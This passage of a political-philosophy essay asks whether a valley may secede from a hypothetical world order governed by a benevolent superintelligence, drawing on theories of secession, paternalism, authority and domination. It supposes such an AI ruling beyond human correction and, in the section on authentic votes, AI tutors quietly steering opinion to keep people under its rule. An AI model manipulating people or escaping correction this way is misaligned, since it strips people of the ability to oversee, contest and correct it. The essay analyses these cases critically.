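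The former state could use Seymour's extra ground if the order denied it self-government. In the weakest form of internal self-determination he describes, a people elects representatives, some of whom hold important positions in the central government. If an AI made all the order's final decisions, there would be no such positions to offer. The order could instead offer a regional government with its own taxes, which Seymour would accept in some cases. But he thinks a minority nation may need a fuller right to determine its own status within the state, and every nation is a minority in a world of 8 billion people.

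Seymour's theory would be harder for the valley to use, because he gives the right to secede only to nations. The valley would need common institutions, a common history and residents who see themselves as a nation, and a 70% vote would not prove any of these.

Buchanan might respond with a concern from his 1995 essay. He wanted states to grant many forms of self-government, and feared that they would refuse if self-government implied a right to secede. But Seymour can answer that his proposal gives states a reason to grant self-government, because doing so protects them from secession. Buchanan's 2021 suggestion goes part of the way towards Seymour's position. It is narrower because it requires only that the state negotiate, but broader because groups that are not nations could use it.

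According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the political philosopher Margaret Moore objects that remedial theory is irrelevant to many groups that want independence, because they are usually motivated by nationalism rather than injustice. The remedial theorist can reply that states are still free to give nations generous self-government, and that many persecuted groups are nations anyway.

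This is a good reply for groups that would settle for self-government. It would not satisfy people who object to the AI's final authority.

### What the valley could claim

The order has not violated the valley's basic rights, annexed it or broken an agreement with it. Under Buchanan's theory, then, the people there who want independence have no right to leave without the order's consent, even if every inhabitant agrees with them. The order could still let them go, but refusing would not be unjust to them.

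Their most promising move would be to ask for self-government. If their claim was reasonable and the order refused to discuss it, they might have a ground for secession under Buchanan's 2021 suggestion. If the order granted self-government and then persistently overrode it, they would have a ground from his original list. But if the order respected their self-government, they would remain under the AI permanently.

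Buchanan once called secession a conservative response to state authority, because secessionists merely replace one state with two of the same kind. The valley's aim is less conservative, because it wants to replace an AI government with a human one. Buchanan's list of injustices concerns how a government treats people, so it doesn't cover the valley's complaint about who governs. To have a case under his theory, the valley would need to show that rule by an unelected AI is itself a serious injustice, whether because people have no vote on who governs, because the order dominates them, or because it overrules them for their own good.

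## Is benevolent paternalism one of those wrongs?

The lack of a vote would probably not be enough to justify the valley's secession under Buchanan's theory. The valley's other two complaints, that the order overrules people for their own good and that it dominates them, fit a benevolent superintelligence better, because it could do both without ever making a mistake.

### What paternalism is

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism*, Gerald Dworkin defines an act as paternalistic if it interferes with a person's liberty or autonomy, is done without their consent, and is done only because the actor believes it will improve the person's welfare or promote their interests or values. Interference can occur without force, through lying or withholding information that the person has a right to have. If people have a right to know the reasons for their ruler's decisions, an AI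 ruler that hid its reasoning to protect them would be acting paternalistically even if it left all their choices open.

Jonathan Quong and Seana Shiffrin put more weight on the attitude behind the act. For Quong, paternalists try to benefit people because they doubt those people's ability to decide well for themselves. For Shiffrin, paternalists take over a matter that properly belongs to someone else because they think their own judgment is better, whether or not they do so for that person's welfare. Suppose the order took over the valley's observatory because it would make more discoveries there. Dworkin would not call this paternalism, because the order would be acting for science, but Shiffrin might.

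A superintelligence's low opinion of human judgment would often be correct, which may make acting on it less insulting. *Paternalism at a Distance* (2024) argues against Quong that a state does not deny or diminish a citizen's moral status by acting on a justified negative judgment about their reasoning or willpower. It also argues that paternalism by a state carries less risk of stigma than paternalism between individuals, because general laws single people out less.

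A seat-belt law applies to careful and careless drivers alike. An AI-governed order might lose this advantage, because a superintelligence that modelled individual minds could let one sister gamble and forbid the other. Treating them differently would be more accurate than a general law, and probably more humiliating.

### The river crossing

Suppose that every spring the valley's eighteen-year-olds swim across a river in flood, as their grandparents did. About 2,500 take part each year, and five drown. The order predicts that the valley's people would reject the custom if they were fully informed, so it forbids the crossing.

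The ban is paternalistic if the order imposes it only for the swimmers' sake. If the ban is also meant to protect rescuers, or teenagers whose families force them to swim, it is easier to defend because part of its purpose is to prevent harm to others.

John Stuart Mill imagined a man about to walk onto an unsafe bridge. A "soft" paternalist would hold him back only to find out whether he knows about the danger, while a "hard" paternalist might stop him even if he does. The order could likewise suspend the crossing for a year and publish the death rate. If people then gave up the custom, no permanent ban would be necessary. If they kept it, they would disagree with the order only about whether the tradition is worth the risk, not about the facts. A permanent ban would be hard paternalism. It would also be what Dworkin calls "strong" paternalism, which interferes because people have the wrong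 ends, whereas "weak" paternalism interferes only because they have chosen bad means to their own ends.

The order could reply that it is following the valley's extrapolated volition, not imposing its own ends. In *Internal and External Paternalism*, Ben-Moshe (2023) calls paternalism "internal" when the paternalist judges people by the standards of their own true or ideal selves, and "external" when the paternalist uses anyone else's standards. He gives the example of Mr R., who was paralysed from the neck down in a riding accident. Mr R. asks his doctors to disconnect his ventilator, but two years earlier he told his wife that he would never prefer death, whatever his physical condition. A doctor who refused his request could claim to be defending Mr R.'s own values.

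Ben-Moshe thinks internal paternalism is easier to justify, especially if the person could come to accept the judgment by thinking it over. This suggests a test for extrapolated volition. If the swimmers would agree with the ban after a long conversation, the ban passes, because the order has anticipated a conclusion they could reach themselves. But a wish at a great "distance", in Yudkowsky's sense, would fail, because an ideal self whose reasons a person could never follow is hardly better than a stranger.

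If the swimmers could be persuaded, the order would need to explain why it doesn't persuade them. Mr R. is in shock and his decision is irreversible, so a doctor has some reason to act first and talk later. But the valley has kept its custom for generations, and a superintelligence could easily find time to talk to 2,500 people a year.

The order would also have to predict that informed people would agree to its interference, not just that they would dislike the crossing. Someone might hope that the crossing dies out and still want the valley to end it without outside help, much as a smoker might want to quit but not want the police to confiscate her cigarettes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a defence of paternalism based on whether everyone would agree to the interference if they had suitable knowledge and motives. People might agree to compulsory seat belts, for example,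 because they know that they give too little weight to the future.

People's extrapolated wishes would also differ from person to person. Even if 90% of the swimmers would, on reflection, endorse the ban, it would still stop 250 people a year from doing something that their ideal selves would want to do.

The order therefore overrides what people want in favor of what they might have wanted. This is easiest to excuse when people have asked for it in advance, as a drinker might ask a friend to take away her car keys, but the people of the valley have not.

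### Raz's defence of authority

In *The Problem of Authority*, the legal philosopher Joseph Raz revisits the question of what could justify subjecting one person's will to another's. His answer, the "service conception", is that authorities exist to serve the people they direct. Himma's *Just cause you're smarter than me* sets out a version in which an authority is justified to the extent that people are more likely to do what right reason requires by following its directives than by following their own judgment.

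A directive from such an authority is meant to replace a person's own weighing of the reasons, not to add one more reason to weigh. For example, a hiker lost in fog will do better to follow a good guide than to average the guide's directions with her own guesses.

A superintelligence seems ideally suited to this role. The reasons that count are those that already apply to the people it directs, and it would know better than they do how to act on those reasons. Most of the swimmers presumably want to live to old age, and a ban would help them do so.

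Raz adds a second condition, that acting on the right reasons must be more important in the matter than deciding for oneself. Drug dosages meet this condition, but the choice of a spouse probably doesn't. The river crossing looks more like the choice of a spouse, because part of its point is that young people choose to face the danger. On this account the order could have authority over medicines and none over the crossing, however well it understood rivers, so it could not have final authority over everything.

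A blunter defence treats government as a service like the water supply. People want safe streets, fair courts and enough food, so if a machine can provide these better than politicians can, it should govern instead. Rost considers a similar argument, that institutions are legitimate to the extent that they produce just outcomes, and calls it the strongest case for AI governance.

But people can usually cancel a service. Rost discusses a more demanding version of the idea, fiduciary theory, which compares a government to a trustee managing someone else's property. People need not have chosen their trustee, but the trustee must act in their interest and the arrangement must remain revocable. The order would fail this last requirement even if it did everything else perfectly.

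Rost also doubts that a superintelligence could meet Raz's standard, which Rost takes to require that people can judge an authority's record for themselves. People can roughly do this with central banks and public health agencies. But a superintelligence might change the world so much that nobody could tell how things would have gone without it, and it could anticipate and shape the measures people used to assess it. In the valley, anyone could check that the drownings had stopped, but it would be much harder to know whether young people were better off without the custom, because no valley would still have it for comparison.

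### Why knowing better is not enough

David Estlund's objection applies even if people can verify that the order knows best. He uses the term "expert/boss fallacy" for the inference that someone has a right to rule because they know more. A doctor may know exactly what her patient should eat, but that doesn't entitle her to control his diet.

Rost finds the same distinction in *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 case about COMPAS, a commercial program that predicts whether offenders will reoffend. The Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges use its scores to inform a sentence, with warnings about the program's limitations, but not to determine it. The order could likewise tell each swimmer their personal risk in the river and leave the choice to them.

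Good advice would achieve much of what the ban does, because swimmers who cared most about surviving would stay on the bank. The disagreement between Raz and Estlund therefore matters mainly for people who hear the best possible advice and reject it. A follower of Raz can say that some of them would still serve their own ends better by obeying, and a follower of Estlund can accept this but deny that it gives anyone the right to make them obey.

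Older objections to expert rule are weaker against a superintelligence. According to Rost, the political scientist Robert Dahl argued that no identifiable group of people has the knowledge and virtue that guardians would need. A superintelligence might have the knowledge, and perhaps the virtue too. Estlund's objection still applies because it does not assume that experts are ignorant or corrupt.

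### Would a friendly superintelligence be a master?

Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, argues that even a superintelligence that cared about people would make them unfree. He uses Philip Pettit's theory, in which a power to interfere is domination only if it is arbitrary, meaning that nothing forces its holder to follow people's interests "according to their own judgements". This is a problem for extrapolated volition, which follows the judgments people would make instead of the ones they do make.

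Sparrow argues that an AI can dominate people even if it interferes only in their interests, because a benevolent dictator is still a dictator. People are free under a government only if they can contest its decisions and check its power when its reasons fail to convince them. The same argument applies to an AI that merely carries out what people decide, like a civil service under a parliament. If people could not stop it from doing something else, they would still depend on its good will.

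Sparrow admits that republican intuitions about liberty would be pushed to their limits if the designers could guarantee that the AI would never want to harm anyone. He still thinks people would be unfree, because the AI could harm them if it wanted to. Their freedom would require an AI that *could not* act against their interests, presumably because its design stopped it from ever wanting to. He doubts that anyone could impose such limits on a superintelligence, and points out that fixing its motives would raise the risk that its idea of people's interests differs from their own.

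This standard may be too strict. Seven billion people could crush the other billion if they all chose to, so by the same reasoning everyone is already dominated. Sparrow could answer that billions of people with different interests seldom act together, whereas the order could act without anyone else's agreement. But if that answer is right, domination depends partly on how hard or unlikely interference is. An order that had kept its word for a century would then dominate people less than one that might break its word tomorrow.

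Domination also has practical effects. Pettit's "eyeball test" is whether people can look each other in the eye without bowing and scraping. Sparrow expects people to fail this test with a superintelligence. They would pander to it as pets do to their owners, and worrying about how it might respond would make planning harder for them.

He concedes that people should perhaps accept such a master in some circumstances. One might be the threat of human extinction, and fear of it is behind some support for handover. Teslo met a resigned lab employee who thought AI rule much better than everyone dying. If the order were the only alternative to extinction, it would be hard to call its rule a grave injustice, at least while the danger lasted.

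### Rost's six tests

Sparrow's argument concerns only freedom. Rost combines it with five other concerns in a set of tests for any proposal to give an AI a role in government, and applies these tests to a superintelligence with a limited mandate.

| Test | What it asks | Result for a superintelligence with a limited role |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Can people assess the reasons for its decisions? | Fails; may require new political theory |
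| Accountability | Can people inspect its conduct, make it answer for it and impose penalties? | Fails, but technical progress could help |
| Corrigibility | Can people correct it or shut it down? | Unsolved, but technical progress could help |
| Non-domination | Can people effectively contest what it does? | Fails; may require new political theory |
| Subsidiarity | Does it act only where lower levels of government cannot cope? | Fails, but better institutions could help |
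| Resilience | Could the rest of the system survive its failure? | Fails, but better institutions could help |

Rost argues that legitimacy, accountability and non-domination would fail together under a superintelligence, because all three depend on people being able to evaluate it independently. A human institution can do badly on one of these tests and well on another. For example, a central bank may be secretive about its reasoning, but a legislature can still question and replace its governor.

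The legitimacy failure depends on how hard the AI's reasons are to follow. Rost separates reasoning that people cannot see, which better tools might fix, from reasoning that no human could follow even with full access to it. The river ban has neither problem, because anyone can see and understand the reason for it, which is five drownings a year. The order would have the second problem if it banned the valley's harvest festival for reasons no human could grasp.

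One could object that a ruler that by definition exceeds human understanding is bound to fail tests drawn from democratic theory. Rost replies that the tests are not rigged, because they give mixed results for existing institutions. Those results show that the tests can distinguish between human institutions, but not that they are fair to a superintelligence. Rost accepts that some of the failures may reveal limits in the theories behind the tests. At most, the failures show that nobody has yet explained how such a ruler could be legitimate.

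### Does any of this justify taking territory?

It takes separate arguments to show that paternalism is wrong, that it makes the order's rule illegitimate, and that it entitles the valley to leave with its land.

The first is fairly easy to support. Interfering with competent adults for their own good requires a strong justification, and the order could take the gentler option of giving advice. But the river ban saves five lives a year, so even people who object to it might not consider it a serious wrong.

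Illegitimacy is harder to establish, because nearly every legitimate state has some paternalistic laws, such as bans on harmful drugs, compulsory pension contributions and motorcycle helmet requirements. The order differs from these states because nobody can effectively contest its decisions. American motorcyclists campaigned against helmet laws and persuaded many states to relax them, whereas the swimmers could only petition the order and hope that it agreed. The case for illegitimacy therefore rests on the order's unchecked authority to impose any ban, and the river ban is one example of its use.

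As with the missing vote, illegitimacy alone would not entitle the valley to territory. Whether paternalism meets Buchanan's threshold depends on how far it goes. If the order assigned people their jobs, chose their spouses and suppressed religions that made them anxious, it would clearly meet the threshold, because it would be violating basic rights on a large scale and its kind motives would not excuse it. The river ban would not meet it, but hundreds of similar bans might if they left the valley with no way of life of its own.

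The hardest case is an order that could interfere in anything but hardly ever does. Buchanan's list consists of wrongs that governments commit, so this order would qualify only if holding such power were itself a wrong. His list does not include domination, though Seymour's open list of just causes could. Sparrow doesn't argue for secession either. He concludes that people should reconsider whether to research AI at all, which would not help anyone born under the order. Domination without much interference therefore probably falls short of the remedial threshold, even if it is enough to make the order illegitimate.

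### Would self-government cure the wrong?

A remedial theorist could say the valley does not need independence to restore the river crossing. The order could give the valley's council full control over local customs. If the council then banned the crossing, that would still be paternalism, but the swimmers could campaign against the ban and stand for election to repeal it.

The swimmers might reply that the order could cancel this arrangement at any time. Sparrow observes that a pet whose owner gives it the run of the house is still a pet. The council might drop a plan for a new, riskier festival because it feared losing its powers, even if the order had never threatened to take them away.

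A benevolent order would often have good reasons to take powers back. Each drowning, for example, would be an argument for making an exception to the valley's self-government. Rost describes how a more capable level of government tends to expand. Local legislatures give it more tasks because it performs them better, emergencies lead it to exceed its mandate, and the boundaries between local and central matters are seldom clear.

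A right to object would be a weak protection. In the European Union, national parliaments can complain that a draft law deals with something better left to member states. If they cast at least a third of the available votes against it within eight weeks, the European Commission must review the draft but may keep it. Rost recounts that parliaments first reached this threshold in 2012, when twelve of them objected to a proposed regulation on the right to collective action. The Commission withdrew the draft, saying it lacked political support in the Council, but did not concede that the parliaments were right. A similar procedure would let the valley ask the order to think again about the river, but would not let the valley refuse.

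The order could offer a firmer grant of self-government, one that it could change only with the valley's consent, and a human court to settle disputes. It would still have the physical power to break its promise, but it would also have the power to overrun an independent valley. Rost points out that reforming institutions does not remove domination that comes from a gap in capability, and redrawing a border does not seem to remove it either. The order's power alone is therefore no reason to prefer secession to irrevocable self-government.

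If the valley seceded, the order would no longer have the authority to stop the crossing there, and doing so would be trespassing on another people's territory. This would matter a great deal to people who object to the order's final authority as such. Under Buchanan's last-resort condition, though, a firm grant of self-government might be enough to rule out secession.

The valley's case would be much stronger if the order refused to make such a grant. Suppose the order offered only powers it could withdraw at will, and withdrew them whenever it thought the valley was about to make a serious mistake. The valley would then have tried the lesser remedy and found that it failed. The order's good intentions would make matters worse in one respect, because they would give it a reason to keep intervening.

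## Can a group leave simply because it wants to?

The valley's supporters of independence have struggled to find a wrong serious enough to justify leaving. Choice theorists think the valley doesn't need one. In *A Theory of Secession*, Wellman imagines a society where parents choose their children's spouses and the children may divorce only if the spouse mistreats them. He thinks those children lack freedom of association, and so do people who are born into a state and may leave only if it treats them unjustly.

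### From free association to self-determination

Harry Beran in 1984 and David Gauthier in 1994 defended choice theories that base the right to secede on consent and freedom of association. Gauthier compared joining a state to marriage: a man may have a right to marry a woman who also chooses him, but not one who rejects him. Likewise, a country has no right to the company of a region that rejects it. Neither philosopher thought that wanting to leave was enough, and Angell and Huseby (2023) note in *Secession and Political Capacity* that both also required the separation to be fair.

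Wellman argues that unlimited freedom of association would lead to anarchy. If everyone could withdraw at will, a state's territory would be full of gaps and it could no longer keep the peace. He therefore has to explain why a state may coerce people who never agreed to join it. He uses a story that Christopher Morris retells in his review of *A Theory of Secession*. Antonio picks up a hitchhiker, Bathsheba, and agrees to take her to the next town but no farther. The town turns out to be full of violent gangs, and she begs him to drive her away. He has a duty to do so, because she is in great danger and he can help with little trouble. Wellman thinks that people likewise may not opt out of a state if this would leave others in chaos.

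This argument doesn't apply to people who could leave without causing chaos. Wellman therefore holds that a group may secede from even a just state on three conditions:

- a majority in the territory votes to leave
- the group is willing and able to run a functioning state
- the state it leaves behind can still function

In 2009 Wellman and Andrew Altman defined functioning as protecting human rights. According to Angell and Huseby, Wellman and Altman took their list of rights from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights but left out Article 21, on democratic government, because they deny that democracy is a human right. On Wellman and Altman's view, the order's lack of elections wouldn't violate anyone's human rights, but the valley could still leave.

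Wellman defends the right to secede without advocating secession. He compares himself to someone who supports no-fault divorce but thinks people separate too often. The distinction would matter a great deal under a superintelligence, which might prove beyond doubt that the valley would be poorer and sicker on its own. Leaving would then be unwise, but the valley's people could still have a right to do it.

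### Why the state's claim to the land gives way

A right to run their own affairs would not obviously entitle the valley's people to land that the order already governs. Wellman answers by asking what entitles a state to that land. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's reconstruction, he argues that a state must justify coercing people, and that the only plausible justification is that it performs necessary functions, above all protecting their basic rights. It may therefore control a territory only if it needs that territory to perform those functions. If a group can perform them for itself, and everyone else can manage without the group's land, the state doesn't need the land, and the group's wish to govern itself defeats the state's claim to it.

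Critics reply that citizens of a democracy already have self-determination in the usual sense, because foreigners don't interfere with them and they all have an equal vote, and that it is unclear why wanting more should entitle them to territory. This objection has little force in the valley, where nobody has a vote on who governs. Choice theory is more controversial as a justification for leaving a democracy than it would be for leaving the rule of an unelected AI.

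Wellman also compares states to parents. Parents have authority over a child only as far as the child needs it, so they may decide less for a sixteen-year-old than for a five-year-old, and nothing for an adult. They lose this authority because the child can now manage without them, even if they have done nothing wrong. In the same way, a perfectly just state can lose its claim to rule people who can look after themselves.

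People are adults when they can run their own lives well enough, even if they never catch up with their parents. A surgeon's daughter is an adult even if she will never know as much medicine as her mother. Under Wellman's theory, a group that wants to leave must likewise be able to govern itself well enough. A superintelligence might reply that humans never grow up, since the gap between its abilities and an adult's could easily be wider than the gap between an adult's and a five-year-old's, but a gap of any size doesn't show that humans fail this test.

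Morris complains that Wellman never says how well a state must perform its functions, and the order could exploit this. Suppose it has prevented every murder in the valley for fifty years, and an independent valley would have two a year, roughly the rate in western Europe today. The order might say that a government that allows two murders a year fails to protect basic rights. But by that standard no earlier government was adequate, and a well-run empire could rightly have annexed any country it would have governed better. Wellman rejects this, because he thinks colonising people is wrong even if it improves their lives. To be consistent, he has to set the standard at a level that ordinary human governments have reached.

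Daniel Weltman disagrees with him about the value of self-determination. *A Cosmopolitan Theory of Secession* (Weltman 2018) argues that groups have only a weak right to self-determination and may secede only if this would make the world better from a cosmopolitan point of view. The valley's people would then have to show that governing themselves was worth two lives a year. They might be able to, but the order would no longer have to justify ruling people who don't need it.

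The order could argue more plausibly that people have lost the ability to govern. After three generations of AI rule, perhaps nobody in the valley knows how to run a court or a power grid. Altman and Wellman deny that a colonial power can cancel a colony's right to secede by withholding the resources the colony needs to show that it could govern itself. By extension, an order that had deliberately kept people ignorant of government could not cite their ignorance as a reason to refuse secession. But if it had offered to teach them and they had declined, the valley might have to learn to govern before it could claim a right to leave.

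### Would the order miss the valley?

If the valley could govern itself, it would easily meet Wellman's conditions. Its 70% vote is more than he requires, and its departure would leave the order with 7,999,800,000 people. At today's birth rates, more babies would be born in the order each day than there are people in the valley.

The remainder condition is an obstacle for some regions of existing states. Catalonia is one of the richer regions of Spain and has about a sixth of its people, so critics can argue that the Spanish welfare state would not survive its departure. But the world order could lose a thousand valleys and still govern 7.8 billion people. It might not need many subjects anyway, because an AI government doesn't depend on them for soldiers or civil servants.

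The condition might still fail if the valley held something irreplaceable, such as the only mine for a metal that the order's computers needed. Wellman would let such a region go if it agreed to share the resource. The order could also claim that protecting anyone requires watching everyone, because one unsupervised valley might build a weapon that killed millions. If that were true, the number of people leaving would not matter.

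The valley is also too small for a common objection to choice theory to apply. Cass Sunstein fears that if a constitution allows secession, minorities will threaten to leave whenever they lose a vote, and so gain a veto over the majority. The valley could not gain such a veto, because the order would lose almost nothing if it left. The order would also have little reason to offer the valley anything to stay.

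### How large a majority?

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy questions why a bare majority should be enough to break up a state when the United States requires a series of supermajorities just to amend its constitution. In *National Self-Determination* (1990), Margalit and Raz would require an "overwhelming majority" whose feelings are deep and lasting. They argue that the decision is irreversible, because a group can choose independence by itself but cannot rejoin a state without the state's agreement.

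This argument is weaker if the order would gladly take the valley back. But it is still reasonable to ask for lasting support, since a 70% vote might reflect one bad year. The valley could vote twice, five years apart, and leave only if it chose independence both times.

A high threshold can let a minority keep a majority under an authority it rejects. If independence needed 80% support, 60,000 people could block 140,000. Gauthier's approach favours a simple majority, because he wants as many people as possible to end up in a political association they want. Alan Patten objects that a region usually contains people who identify with both sides. He thinks it is better for everyone to get some of what they want, through self-government within the state, than for a majority to get everything and the rest nothing. This compromise is sensible when people disagree about language or schools, but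 it offers much less to people whose main objection is that an AI has the final say, because the AI would still have the final say under self-government.

Whatever the threshold, some people will be outvoted. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that they might receive dual citizenship, or compensation for losses under the new state's laws. Lister (2015), in *Self-Determination, Dissent, and the Problem of Population Transfers*, warns that many independence movements of the last century ended in forced or semi-forced removals. No major theorist supports such removals, but Lister thinks many theorists fail to address the problem. The order could easily build good homes elsewhere for the valley's 60,000 opponents of independence, but those who accepted might still feel that their neighbours' vote had driven them out.

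### Who draws the boundary?

The result also depends on where the voting area ends. Suppose a neighbouring town has 150,000 people, of whom 30,000 favour independence. If the town votes with the valley, support falls from 70% to just under 49% and the proposal fails. Suppose instead that 50,000 of the valley's opponents live in two southern towns with a combined population of 60,000. If those towns stay with the order, support in the rest of the valley rises to 93%. The number of people in a state they don't want falls from 60,000 to 20,000, made up of 10,000 opponents in the rest of the valley and 10,000 supporters in the southern towns.

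People cannot settle the boundary by voting, because they would first have to decide who could vote on it. Margalit and Raz jokingly ask whether everyone whose surname begins with "g" and ends with "e" could veto membership of a state. The valley would need to base its boundary on something other than a vote, and could point to its existing administrative border or to the places where its people have built their lives. It would have good reason not to let the world order draw the boundary, since a superintelligence that could predict every household's vote could draw one that defeated any independence movement.

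Margalit and Raz thought an impartial tribunal would be far better than letting groups judge their own cases. They rejected such a tribunal only because no international body could enforce its rulings. An AI-governed order could enforce any ruling, but it would not be impartial in a dispute about its own authority. Groups would still lack a tribunal that was both impartial and able to enforce its rulings, so a similar argument for letting them decide would apply.

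### Can a vote be authentic if the governor shapes opinion?

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the term "authentic voice" for the problem of what counts as a group's genuine decision. It mainly discusses how large the majority must be, but under a superintelligence even a unanimous vote might not be authentic.

Margalit and Raz treat the right to self-determination as settling who decides, not what is best. On this view, the order could not replace the valley's vote with a forecast, even an exact one, because the valley would not have made the decision. Skipping the vote would also deprive people of the campaign, in which some of them might change their minds.

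Influence is a worse problem than prediction. Suppose support for independence falls from 70% to 40% over twenty years. The order may have won people over by lifting its ban on the river crossing and listening more. Or the AI tutors in the valley's schools may have mentioned failed small states slightly more often than successful ones, without saying anything false. Voters could not easily tell which had happened, and the order could not solve this by staying out of the campaign if it had taught every voter since childhood.

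Human governments also shape opinion, through schools and public broadcasting, so a fair vote cannot require voters whom nobody has influenced. A more realistic test is whether the influence would still work if people knew about it. People who learned that the order had won them over by lifting the ban would probably not mind, but those who learned about the tutors would feel manipulated. If the order had used manipulation to create a majority for staying, the valley would have a claim to a new vote under fairer conditions, perhaps after a generation of schools and news run by humans, but not to immediate independence, because nobody would know what its people really wanted.

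A vote to leave would usually be more credible than a vote to stay, because the order's influence over voters would usually favor staying. If 70% of the valley's residents vote to leave anyway, they have done so despite that influence. This reasoning fails if the order secretly wants them to leave.

### Nations

Wellman allows any majority to secede, whatever its members have in common. Margalit and Raz give the right only to "encompassing groups", whose culture covers many parts of life and marks the people who grow up in it. Members recognise one another as members and see belonging to the group as an important part of their identity. Membership depends on who people are rather than what they have achieved, and the group is too large for everyone to know everyone else. Nations are the obvious example, but some religious groups also qualify. Margalit and Raz think people's well-being depends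 so much on the prosperity and self-respect of these groups that each group should decide for itself whether it needs a state.

The valley might qualify if the river crossing and harvest festival belong to a wider way of life. It would also have to leave for the right reasons. Margalit and Raz say that Katanga, a mining province of the Congo, could not claim self-determination merely to keep its uranium. A valley that wanted to protect its customs from the order would pass this test.

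David Miller argues more cautiously that nations have a strong claim to independence, which becomes a right only if nothing weighty counts against it. He says that compatriots have special obligations to one another and need institutions to fulfil them, and that people will share their wealth only with those they regard as fellow nationals. The argument about sharing wealth would be much weaker under the order, which could redistribute wealth whether or not people felt solidarity. The argument about obligations might become stronger, because if a machine fed and cared for everyone, the valley's people could fulfil few of their obligations to one another unless they took some of that work back.

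### Peoples and alienated citizens

Margaret Moore and Anna Stilz look for a shared political life rather than a shared culture. For Moore, a people is a group that has a common political identity and a history of cooperation, is willing and able to govern a distinct territory, and occupies that territory justly. Such a group has a claim to govern itself there, though other considerations may outweigh it. The former state fits this description well, since its 5 million people once ran a country together. The valley's people would have to point to a more modest shared history, such as decades of running their own council.

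Stilz (2015), in *Decolonization and Self-Determination*, asks why colonies had a right to independence. If the reason was only that colonial powers abused people, she argues, a reformed empire that protected human rights could have kept its colonies. In 1919 the League of Nations tried to create something of this kind by placing some territories under "mandates", with a commission that required annual reports from the governing powers and publicised abuses. Stilz thinks most people would object even to a benevolent colonial government, because citizens want to be "makers" of their institutions and not just "takers" of what those institutions provide.

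The AI-governed order resembles an ideal mandate in that it protects people's rights and feeds them, but they make none of its final decisions. Stilz's argument therefore applies easily to it. She holds that people who are persistently alienated from their institutions have a pro tanto claim to redraw political boundaries, and that their claim is stronger if they also lack representation. The valley's supporters of independence could complain of both alienation and a lack of representation.

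Stilz doesn't conclude that they may secede. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, her later work would give most such groups more self-government within the state, because without injustice their claim to secede would rarely outweigh the value of stability and the risk of violence. But Stilz was thinking of states that might fight a civil war. If the order could let the valley leave without violence, one of the main reasons for offering it only self-government would no longer apply.

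### Permanent minorities

A permanent minority in a democracy cannot hope to win the next election, as other losing voters can, because it disagrees with the rest of the country about what the state is for. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of people who want a religious state but live in one that firmly separates church and state. As long as they stay, they can expect to lose on the matters they care about most, even if they respect everyone's rights.

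People who reject AI rule would be in a similar position. They could not hope to win a later vote, because the order holds no elections for final authority. But nobody has yet worked out a full theory of secession for permanent minorities. Such a theory would have to explain why they need independence instead of self-government within the order. The valley's people have a fairly good answer, since no amount of self-government would remove the AI's final authority. Their values would also have to be compatible with justice. The slaveholders of the American South were a permanent minority too, but that gave them no claim to secede.

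### Could people leave just because they reject AI rule?

Suppose a group's members share only their opposition to the order. They speak different languages, follow different religions and have never governed anything together. They would not be an encompassing group, because people join by holding an opinion and the opinion concerns only one part of life. They would also not be a people in Moore's sense, although a long campaign in one place might eventually give them a history of cooperation. The Amish, for example, began with a religious dispute in the 1690s and now have a distinctive language, dress and way of life.

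Opposition to AI might also be a poor basis for a state. Maguire, in *Self-Determination and Secession*, argues that religious identity is too narrow to be a state's dominant identity because it would alienate too many residents. A new state that defined itself by rejecting AI could likewise alienate the valley's 60,000 opponents of independence, who had wanted to keep the AI.

Choice theory would still give such a group a right to secede if its members formed a majority somewhere and could run a state. But suppose there were 40 million of them, half a percent of the order's population, spread too thinly to win a vote in any territory. Choice theory would then give them no right to secede. Margalit and Raz would let them move, as individuals, under ordinary immigration rules.

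The permanent-minority view could offer the 40 million more. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a hypothetical international body that would assign such a group other territory to govern. For example, after the Second World War, some people proposed giving part of Germany to a Jewish state. The order could similarly offer thinly inhabited land, and could presumably make it habitable first. The 40 million would then have a country without outvoting anyone who already lived there, but the AI they were trying to leave would have provided it.

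## Could people govern themselves without advanced AI?

Under choice theory, the valley could leave only if it met the viability condition. To meet it, people there would have to run courts, police, schools and hospitals without the superintelligence that has run them until now. Whether they could do this depends partly on the standard they would have to reach.

### A fixed standard or a comparative one

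A fixed standard lists what any legitimate government must provide and sets a minimum for each item. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Wellman is vague about the list but appears to include basic rights and justice, public order and essential infrastructure. He might also include the more important welfare rights, which would presumably cover some health care. Under a comparative standard, the new government would have to do these things as well as the AI-governed order does.

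Many human governments met the fixed standard long before AI. In 1905, Norway had working courts, an elected parliament and compulsory schooling, and ran them all without computers. No human government could meet the comparative standard if it were compared with a superintelligence, so the choice of standard almost decides the valley's case.

The comparative standard is also odd because the valley could qualify one year and lose its right the next if the order improved its own hospitals, even though nothing in the valley had changed. And Wellman requires only that people can govern themselves well enough, not that they have the best government available.

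Still, some people would lose the order's protection without having agreed to it. Adults who vote to leave can accept a worse health service for themselves, but the valley's children cannot make that choice, which is a reason to set the fixed standard high.

### Avoidable child deaths

In England and Wales, about 150 of every 1,000 babies born in 1900 died before their first birthday, compared with about 4 today. Britain in 1900 was a viable state, but a government that let 150 babies in 1,000 die today, when vaccines and antibiotics are cheap, would be failing badly. The minimum expected of a government has risen as medicine has improved, and there is no obvious reason for it to stop rising after the handover to AI.

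Suppose that 2,500 babies are born in the valley each year and that the order has almost ended infant deaths. If an independent valley had the same infant mortality rate as England and Wales today, about ten babies a year would die. Five people a year die swimming across the river, but unlike the babies, they chose to take the risk.

The argument against raising the minimum is that the order could keep raising it. Each new treatment would add to what a legitimate government must provide, until the fixed standard was effectively the comparative one and the ruler controlled the test for leaving.

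It seems better to tie the minimum to what the valley could reasonably make or buy. A government is not at fault for lacking a drug it can't obtain. But if the order offers the drug at the border and the valley's government refuses it because a machine designed it, the government fails the child. Courts already treat Jehovah's Witnesses similarly. Adults may refuse blood transfusions for themselves, but judges often overrule parents who refuse them for a child whose life is at stake. On this view, the ten deaths would not rule out independence, but the valley would have to accept medicine from outside.

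### Would people still know how?

People who have relied on AI all their lives may not be able to run a hospital without it, even to a low standard. Research from 2025 and 2026 gives some support for this concern, but the results conflict.

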